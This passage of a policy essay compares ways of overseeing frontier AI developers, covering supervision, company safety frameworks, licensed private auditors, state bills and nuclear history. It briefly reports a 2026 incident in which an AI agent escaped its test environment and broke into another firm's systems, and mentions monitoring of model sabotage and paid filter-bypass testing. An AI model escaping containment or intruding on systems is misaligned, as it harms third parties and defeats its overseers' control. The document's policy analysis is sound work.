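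The draft SAFE AI Act is the closest to Wills's proposal. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and his co-authors think is far too long.

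Other members of Congress want the government to control much more than testing. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced models, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Pramila Jayapal borrows from banking more directly than Wills does. Her plan would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is still an outline and does not define an AI company.

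Members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Capture and discretion

OpenAI's support for regulation has aroused suspicion. When the company asked California to tighten its AI safety law in August 2026, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that it wanted a barrier against competitors. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the few laboratories at the frontier. That protects small firms for now, but a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would have to meet requirements OpenAI had helped to shape. Anderljung and his co-author acknowledged that regulation could concentrate the market, and wanted governments to subsidise smaller developers and enforce competition law.

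Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, can also happen more quietly. A supervisor who spends years among a company's engineers may start to think like them and hope to join them on a much higher salary. Wills lists this among the main risks of his proposal. Supervision is more vulnerable to capture than fixed rules because it depends heavily on the supervisors' judgement and much of their work is confidential.

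Defenders of supervision answer with methods from banking and nuclear power. An agency can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait several years before taking a job in the industry, and have another body review their work. It can also examine the same question at several companies, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot. But supervisors who move take with them the detailed knowledge of one company that made supervision attractive, and a long ban on industry jobs will put off some of the engineers the agency most needs to hire.

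The other objection is that supervisors would have too much power and answer to too few people. They could treat one company more harshly than another, and companies might not know in advance what would satisfy them. There is a precedent for this worry in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the administration barred the company from federal contracts. An administration that could also delay a company's releases could put more pressure on it, and could claim to be acting out of concern for safety.

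Wills concedes much of this. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, says supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability. He would therefore allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision is likely to work, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The case for the first is the weakest, because governments have barely begun to enforce the alternatives.

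Anthropic's draft would limit officials' discretion by requiring a judge's order, which would make it harder for an administration to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company. The government would also have to prove the danger in court, against a company that knew more about the model than anyone else involved.

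## The case for developers leading

The case for leaving most decisions to developers starts with their knowledge. A company that knows its model better than the government's experts do may be the best judge of it, though the same knowledge will make the company hard to beat in court. Supporters add that the technology changes faster than rules can, that early rules tend to aim at the wrong thing, and that politicians could abuse control over something as general as AI.

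Few advocates of developer leadership want companies to answer to nobody. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks most proposals for governing AI are premature and prefers technical defences and private forms of governance, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, offers what he calls "a defense of doing less" in *Law Proofing the Future*. He wants courts to deal with AI through existing injury, contract and criminal law. Courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, so the developer would still decide whether a model was safe to release.

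Dickinson makes the same argument about printing presses and elevators, and has no obvious stake in AI companies. Ball, by contrast, now works for OpenAI. He announced the move in June 2026, The Free Press reported, after he had set out his main arguments. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The companies have the most obvious interest in leading, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both ask Congress for binding rules.

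### Knowledge, speed and early mistakes

The staff who train a model know what went into it, which abilities appeared during training, and what an earlier version did before they corrected it. They also have the computing power to repeat a test hundreds of times. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the scattered, changing facts that good decisions depend on. Dickinson believes AI makes this problem worse because regulators have to guess where the technology is going.

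Hayek was thinking of facts spread across a whole economy, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and an official with the right to ask could get many of the relevant facts from them.

The argument from speed has better evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how US officials took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Dickinson adds that agencies facing such burdens often avoid making rules and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement that the public cannot easily follow. Caputo sees the delay as a reason to rebuild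 expert government, and proposes that agencies use AI to process the comments and evidence.

An early rule may also measure the wrong thing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its supporters chose that figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September, the same month OpenAI released the first version of o1. That model works through a problem at length before answering, so its performance depends partly on the computing power used to run it, which the bill did not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

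Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement and so bringing about the world people wanted to avoid. But he and Ramakrishnan still supported regulation, concluding from the o1 case that the law should cover large developers as companies. Developers misplace thresholds too. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic could change the wording within months, however, which was an advantage over a legislature.

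### The fear of political misuse

People use the same AI models to write software, teach children and plan military operations, so an official who can hold a model back has influence over far more than safety. Dickinson lists selective enforcement as one of the constant dangers of regulation. Ball worries about error as well as malice, and argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that policy becomes brittle when a few officials with little context decide for everyone.

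A recent change in American law makes it easier for a president to misuse an AI regulator. Caputo recounts that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a ninety-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A president could now probably dismiss the head of a new AI regulator for refusing to punish or favour a company.

Late on a Friday afternoon earlier that month, the Commerce Department had placed Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control. Anthropic said this barred it from giving foreign nationals access even inside the United States, according to The Free Press. Officials can evidently act abruptly against a developer, though that does not prove a political motive. They also acted abruptly in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Ball discussed with Persuasion.

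A ban on one company, such as the export control, would at best gain time. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) estimates that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind, and open-source models less than a year. The same is true when a developer decides by itself to hold a model back.

A chief executive, too, could misuse control over a general technology. Defenders of developer leadership can answer that there are several companies and only one federal government, so customers can leave a company that treats them badly for another. But competition between companies also pushes them to release models early.

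### How a safety framework works

Developers lead mainly through safety frameworks. A company that writes down its thresholds and responses in advance will find it harder to make excuses when a profitable model is ready.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could open new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to executives, who make the decisions and are overseen by a board committee.

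Anthropic's thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by the models themselves, and automated research. The company has no threshold for cyberattack, although it restricted Mythos because of that ability. Developers that write their own frameworks also choose which dangers those frameworks cover.

The handling of a later model, Mythos 5, shows where outsiders get involved. Anthropic counts the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if the company sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, automation is a plausible cause, and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together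 made training nine times as effective in a normal year, they would make it about 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a doubled year.

Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026. It explained that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose such changes. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint members of the board, and can then approve the changes without agreement from anyone outside Anthropic's governance.

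Anthropic's staff run the tests, with outside testers "as appropriate". Since October 2024 the company has not committed to a fixed list of tests, because the best ones change too often. Its staff must instead build an argument from whatever evidence they have.

Anthropic's experts judge the results and draft a risk report, which their colleagues criticise. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final version. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, but it chooses them and need not take their advice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review of the chapter on misaligned models by Claude, the company's own model.

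Anthropic also chooses the safeguards. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Outsiders help test its filters, and the company pays those who find ways around them. Anthropic set a goal for its internal testers to find as many serious weaknesses in the filters against chemical and biological weapons as all of these outsiders combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, though Anthropic graded the result itself.

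Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer sign off the risk report and any plans that depend on it, and no outsider has a vote. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only if it rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

Anthropic then publishes a redacted version of the report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models, and Mythos 5 was already in use in June. Full outside review is required only if Anthropic itself both concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and redacts the public report so heavily that readers cannot judge it. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

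The August report's section on automated research did get an outside review, from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR saw a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

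### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had crossed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If it could not install them immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

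A rewrite that took effect on 24 February dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

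Anthropic still makes narrower promises about models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make that case and its own precautions are weaker. In other circumstances it may pause but has not promised to. Anthropic has therefore committed to waiting when doing so would least harm its competitive position, and is largely free to proceed when a less careful rival is close behind. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

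Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one developer would achieve little, but that is a better argument for common rules than for leadership by developers. The company draws the same conclusion, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

### Regulatory capture

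Those who distrust regulators reply that the companies would end up controlling outside oversight anyway. An agency without experts has to borrow them from the industry, and their advice partly reflects the industry's interests. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A large developer has much to gain from the wording of a rule and can pay people to work on it, while the harm from a bad rule is spread thinly over everyone else.

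If a developer persuades an agency to accept a weak test for biological dangers, the public is no safer than if the company had set the test itself, and may be worse off because the test now has the authority of law. This risk of capture is a good reason to regulate carefully, but putting the developer in charge does not remove the conflict of interest that makes capture harmful, because that conflict is the developer's own. Relying on courts, as Dickinson prefers, deals with the problem better because the injured party in a lawsuit can bring its own experts.

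### Judging one's own product

The physicist Max Tegmark made the main objection to developer leadership in a debate with Ball hosted by Liron Shapira. He argued that companies selling medicines, cars or aircraft have to satisfy scientists with no conflict of interest that the benefits outweigh the harms, and that the same should apply to superintelligence. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. But the government writes those standards and can order a recall, whereas AI developers write most of their own thresholds.

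A developer can face considerable pressure. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026 while its staff were deciding whether its research had crossed the threshold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, replies that competition can also reward caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect. His evidence is his own recollection, and rivals can copy a published report more easily than an expensive delay. The same essay also proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and the pace of development.

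Customers will leave a company whose model ruins their data. They have less reason to leave if the model works well for them but also helps a stranger make a pathogen.

Dickinson relies on liability. Courts develop the general law case by case, which suits harms that happen often and on a small scale, such as a chatbot's false statements about someone. If the first case is about an engineered epidemic, the court's ruling will come too late to prevent it.

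Disclosure has produced more than the other replies. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The admission is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), and outsiders could hardly have discovered the fault. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, though not on whether its decisions were right.

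Anthropic still decides how much to disclose. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from METR's work on the speed of its research, which made that work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Without seeing the redacted passages, readers cannot tell how much of the secrecy protects the public rather than Anthropic's business.

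## The case for private overseers licensed by government

An outsider who could read the passages Anthropic redacted could judge whether the redactions protect the public or only the company's business. Under a system of supervision, that outsider would be a government official. Other proposals give the job to private organisations, which the government would license if it found them competent and independent enough to check AI developers. Supporters hope this would put developers under public authority without requiring a government agency that knows as much as the developers do.

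Ball (2025) worked out such a scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, more than a year before he joined OpenAI. He drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, a government licenses several private regulators for the same field. A company has to choose one, but can switch to another that costs less or works more efficiently. Hadfield and Clark expected these regulators to write requirements, check compliance and punish violations, as agencies do, and also to invent new methods, some using AI. Competition gives a private regulator a reason to improve its methods, but also a reason to go easy on its clients, since a company may well prefer the regulator that finds the fewest violations.

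### How Ball's scheme would work

Ball kept the competition but made entry voluntary. A legislature would first create a commission to license the private overseers. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials such as the head of the government's AI testing centre, and Congress and the president would fill the others, ideally from outside government. The commission would judge applicants on technical ability and independence from the industry. It would have no broad rulemaking power, because Ball wants to keep it from extending its reach.

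Each overseer would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose an overseer or stay out of the scheme. Once a year, each overseer would audit the developers that had chosen it and certify those that met its standards.

These standards are supposed to demand more than the law does. Under American negligence law, a company that took reasonable care usually does not have to pay for the harm it caused, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. An overseer would set a higher standard of care in advance and check that the developer met it.

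In return, a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse its models. If a criminal used one of those models to defraud thousands of pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover the developer's own use of its models. If an agent escaped from a company's test environment and broke into another firm's systems, as happened in 2026, that firm could still sue.

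Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, because the uses of a telephone are too varied for the company to answer for all of them. He also thinks courts would set poor standards for AI, because judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first ones, based on whichever case arrived first. By most estimates, only about half of the money awarded in such lawsuits reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

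Ball himself points out a weakness in the telephone comparison. Many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, and they accept binding rules in exchange for it. An AI developer could leave Ball's scheme whenever the rules became inconvenient, though it would then lose its protection.

Ball also offers weaker versions of the protection. The protection could stop, for example, when the damage passed $500 million or more than a set number of people died. Or a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise. A cut-off would suit frontier AI better than full protection, because the harms that most worry people are the ones that would exceed it. But Ball warns that weaker protection would attract fewer companies.

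Full protection would attract more developers, and they would have an obvious reason to look for the most lenient overseer. Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. If two developers used the same lax overseer and one released a model that caused a major disaster, the commission could revoke the overseer's licence, and both developers would lose their protection. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients. But the penalty would deter only companies that expected the commission to use it, and a commission might hesitate if revoking one licence exposed half the industry to lawsuits.

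### Why not an agency

Ball's first practical objection to a government regulator is that it may be underfunded. He reports that the bureau enforcing export controls on AI chips lacked the funds to do so properly and used outdated computer systems, even though both parties supported the controls. Private overseers could raise money from philanthropists and other private sources. He also expects that overseers will need to use AI heavily, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Companies might also share secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use them in an enforcement case.

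Ball's political objection to a single central regulator is that it would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Doctors, lawyers and teachers might press it to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed human to review an AI's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

He leaves hiring off his list of problems peculiar to government because, he says in a footnote, the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited able staff. He expects private overseers, like governments, to know less than the developers, although he thinks the gap would be smaller. So instead of government ignorance, this leading advocate of private oversight bases his case mainly on how governments spend money, buy technology and respond to pressure.

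### What has become law

California's SB 813 began close to Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where he held a fellowship when he wrote his proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed in the legislature. In the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

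Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. In court, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". With the presumption gone, a developer has little to gain from volunteering beyond a better reputation and some help in court.

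A companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell the audits the law covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

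Illinois made audits compulsory through SB 315. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood before the governor signed it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year and provide everything the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law. Since the law mainly requires a company to write a safety framework and follow it, the auditor will largely check the company against rules the company wrote itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

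Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it, and would have the right to see unredacted documents and question staff.

| Scheme | Who licenses the overseer | Who pays the overseer | What follows a bad finding |
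|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | A government commission | Unsettled; he expects private and philanthropic money | The overseer can withdraw the developer's protection from lawsuits |
| California, SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | The developer may pay, at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The law prescribes no consequence for the developer |
| California, AB 1405 | The same agency, through a register | The auditor's client; the auditor pays the state an annual fee | The client receives the report |
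| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody; auditors must follow accepted auditing standards | The developer | State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The developer | The centre can refer the case to the Attorney General or another agency |

Bad auditors face clearer penalties than bad developers do. California can remove an auditor from its register and refer it to the Attorney General, and the federal draft would let the testing centre suspend or revoke a verifier's licence. But these schemes mainly improve how models are measured. None of them lets the overseer stop a release, so that decision stays with the developer.

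The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling in June 2026 for qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The authorities would block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Under the company's accompanying framework, evaluators would publish a review of each developer's risk report, say whether they disagreed with its main conclusions, and judge whether the redactions were appropriate. Two years earlier, Anthropic had expected the law to require some form of outside testing but thought it too soon to say what the standards should be.

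### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies without waiting for a law. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers could see a dangerous ability emerge during training, whereas an annual auditor might read about it months later. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, under which an outside auditor has the narrower task of checking that a company's own monitoring works.

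METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of what outsiders can do with inside information. METR suspected that a threshold had been crossed before Anthropic declared that it had. But Anthropic could redact the review.

A promise also leaves the company in control. No government licenses these evaluators, and the company can change its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge on safeguards. The draft SAFE AI Act would require companies to give access, but to government evaluators.

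### Judging the judges

Licensing would reduce the expertise problem but not remove it. Officials could rely on an overseer to determine whether a particular model could help someone make a virus, but they would still have to judge whether the overseer's method is good, which takes much of the same knowledge.

Suppose one applicant for a licence gives a model a single attempt at each test question, while another lets it use software tools and try a hundred times. The second will find more of the model's dangerous abilities, but it will also charge more and annoy more developers. An official who does not understand elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, might conclude that the first applicant is more efficient.

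The office would at least have less to do than an agency that tested every model. It would examine a few overseers' methods every year or two and could learn a lot by comparing them. If two overseers independently tested the same model and reached different conclusions, even officials with modest technical knowledge would know where to start asking questions. The office would still need staff with interactional expertise, but far fewer than full supervision would require.

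An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission set standards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed that version, objecting that no seven people could know enough to judge AI audits in fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state will thus rely for some of its knowledge on the companies whose auditors it designates. Engineers from rival companies may spot one another's self-serving arguments, but all of their employers would benefit from lenient audits.

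Similar borrowing could weaken the federal schemes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's June blueprint, in which the government's testing centre would certify private assessors. The centre would write the assessors' methods with the developers, partly using measurements the developers supplied. Khan argues that whoever defines the measure of how far AI is speeding up its own development will in effect decide what counts as dangerous. Even an honest assessor can give a dangerous model a good report if the developers helped to write a weak test.

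Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge overseers by results, such as how many incidents of injury or property damage their clients' models cause. This would work for fraud, which happens often enough to count, but it would reveal very little about how well an overseer prevents engineered epidemics. An overseer whose clients have never caused one may have been careful or merely lucky, so the licensing office would have to judge its methods instead.

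### Five clients

Only about five companies develop frontier models in the United States, and a private overseer needs their business. If three overseers shared five developers, at least one overseer would have no more than one client. An overseer with a single client might have to close if it lost that client over a harsh report, whereas a large accounting firm has many others to rely on.

SB 813 tries to protect auditors by forbidding any payment that depends on the result. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire another auditor next year, and the auditor will know that while writing the report. Staff can also have conflicts of interest, because many of the people qualified to check frontier developers have worked for them and may own their shares. Ball suggests making employees sell such shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off overseers' boards,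 and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Limiting that proportion would also limit how much the overseer knew about building models.

Ball's collective penalty does not help much here either. It depends on developers sharing an overseer, so that each has a stake in how well the others behave. If every developer had its own, revoking the overseer's licence would punish only the company that caused the harm.

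Other remedies would change who chooses the overseer or who pays. Khan mentions rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Anthropic's June framework suggests government funding, or a common pool of money, so that evaluators do not depend on any one company. These measures would do more for independence than a rule about fees. They would also remove much of the competition that attracted Hadfield, Clark and Ball to private regulators, because developers could no longer reward better overseers by choosing them. With so few clients, a government would probably have to give up some of that competition to get auditors willing to report unfavorable findings.

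Khan questions whether private assessors are needed at all. Governments use them when there is too much work for officials alone, as in FedRAMP, a federal programme in which private assessors check the security of cloud services. She argues that, with about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster to set up because nobody would first have to build an industry of certified assessors. The trade associations that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 described that industry as "virtually non-existent". Government assessors would not depend on developers for fees, and they could work more closely with the agencies that hold classified information about weapons.

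Defenders of private assessment can reply that counting companies understates the work, because each developer has several models, updates them often, and uses some only internally. OpenAI's blueprint adds that tests before release may not show the government how abilities develop between releases. It recommends that private assessors regularly examine internal models, security and safeguards, and it favors several sources of expertise over a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that the work could grow and that a mix of government and private assessment would then be reasonable.

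The blueprint's preference for several assessors is partly persuasive, because a flaw in one agency's tests would affect every model it examined. Ball's argument about money is weaker against Khan. If Congress would not pay for good government testers, it might not pay for a good licensing office either, although the office would cost less. Running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, and Khan expects the main expenses to be secure computing facilities and salaries for scarce experts. Private assessors would compete for the same experts but would not be bound by government pay scales.

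Private assessors would not keep politics out of oversight either. A president who wanted to punish a developer could not order a private auditor to do it, but could pressure the office that licensed the auditor. The draft Great American AI Act would place that office in the Commerce Department, which abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June.

The two sides are closer on testing models for weapons risks. Ball's own list of safeguards that oversight should encourage includes giving models to the government before release to test for national security dangers. Government testers could handle the tests that require classified knowledge, while private overseers could check a developer's security, monitoring and internal use of its models, work that takes more time and involves fewer state secrets.

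## Whether paying for nuclear weapons, rockets and AI gave governments understanding

The history of nuclear weapons and rockets only partly supports the argument from public funding, which assumes that paying for a technology normally gives officials the kind of classified knowledge they have about nuclear weapons. Officials learned far more from some programmes than from others, and well-funded experts made mistakes that killed people.

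### The bomb

The US Army spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. That is less than $50 billion in today's money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Few of the people who did the work were government employees. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory under contract.

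The project depended on what the contractors knew. The first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944 and lost power within a day, because the reaction produced xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more because they distrusted calculations that nobody had tested at full scale. Fuel in the extra channels made up for the lost neutrons. An Army officer could have read the whole contract and still not understood that the reactor would need those channels.

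Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for the view that paying for a technology gives a government understanding of it. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the laboratories in 1947. It kept the contractors, including the University of California, which went on running Los Alamos, but the scientists could now work on the same problems for decades. From 1952, a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, gave officials rival designs and a second opinion.

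The laboratories still badly underestimated their largest test. On 1 March 1954 the Commission exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos had predicted about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6, which splits when a neutron strikes it and releases tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They had expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, and each split released more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions.

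Officials could not have caught this error by asking the designers better questions, because the designers did not know about it. The Los Alamos scientists had more of what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise than anyone else in the world, and they still missed one reaction. But they were able to work out afterwards what had happened and allow for it in later designs.

The Commission also misjudged the fallout, which fell on inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The Americans began evacuating the islanders only about two days later, and one of the fishermen died that September. Like the British scientists who were wrong about Cumbrian sheep after Chernobyl, the Commission's experts knew more about the physics than about how the fallout would affect people living nearby.

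In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission over a different problem, which was that it had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. A law passed in August 1954 had given it both duties and let private companies own reactors. By the early 1970s, engineers at the Commission's own laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems in large reactors would work when needed. Some of them said so at public hearings that began in 1972, and critics accused the Commission of having played down such doubts to protect the industry. Congress gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government had paid for the research and employed people who understood it, but they worked for an agency whose duty to promote nuclear power gave it a reason to ignore them.

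### Rickover's staff

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme, which Buchanan presents as a model for AI. Westinghouse and General Electric built the reactors, and Rickover worked extremely hard to be a knowledgeable customer.

According to *Rickover's Lessons*, by Charles Yang, a former adviser at the Energy Department, each engineer who joined Rickover's office had to submit a plan for 854 hours of study in metallurgy, physics and chemistry, or 16 hours a week for about a year. Rickover also worked with Oak Ridge to set up a reactor school that turned out about 100 graduates a year. Contractors sent students there too, so their engineers learned the same material as the government's.

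Rickover then posted technical staff permanently at the contractors' sites. They reported directly to him, and he warned them not to become friendly with the people they were watching, telling one that even their dogs should keep apart. He did not keep that distance himself. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth more than $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built his submarines.

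Yang's most useful example is zirconium, a metal that could hold reactor fuel because it withstands heat and lets neutrons through. In 1949 the world's output of the purified metal would have fitted in a shoebox. The Atomic Energy Commission issued an ordinary contract for more, but after a year the companies had failed to scale up production. In 1950 Rickover got permission to have the metal made at a Westinghouse site under his supervision, with the federal Bureau of Mines purifying it. He invited companies to bid only after capacity had risen to thousands of tons. "Rickover made us do it", Westinghouse said when the Secretary of the Navy asked how it had managed the increase.

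Yang runs a think tank that promotes industrial policy, and he tells the story as an admirer. The comparison is also imperfect, because Rickover changed who made the metal as well as how closely the government watched. But the government paid both before and after he took over, so payment cannot explain the difference.

Rickover had authority as well as staff. War on the Rocks recounts how the Navy, at his prompting, ordered him to report to the Commission's reactor division while keeping a naval post. He drafted the requirement for a nuclear submarine himself, and the chief of naval operations signed it in August 1949. If either the Commission or the Navy refused him something, he could reply that it was a priority for the other. His office has outlasted him, and Yang writes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that the Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since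 the 1950s.

Like the Commission, Rickover both promoted reactors and judged whether they were safe. He may have avoided the Commission's fate because sailors had to live a few metres from his reactors, and a bad accident at sea could have ended his programme. An AI company's staff do not bear a model's risks in the same way, nor would a government department that wanted the model for its own use.

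### Rockets

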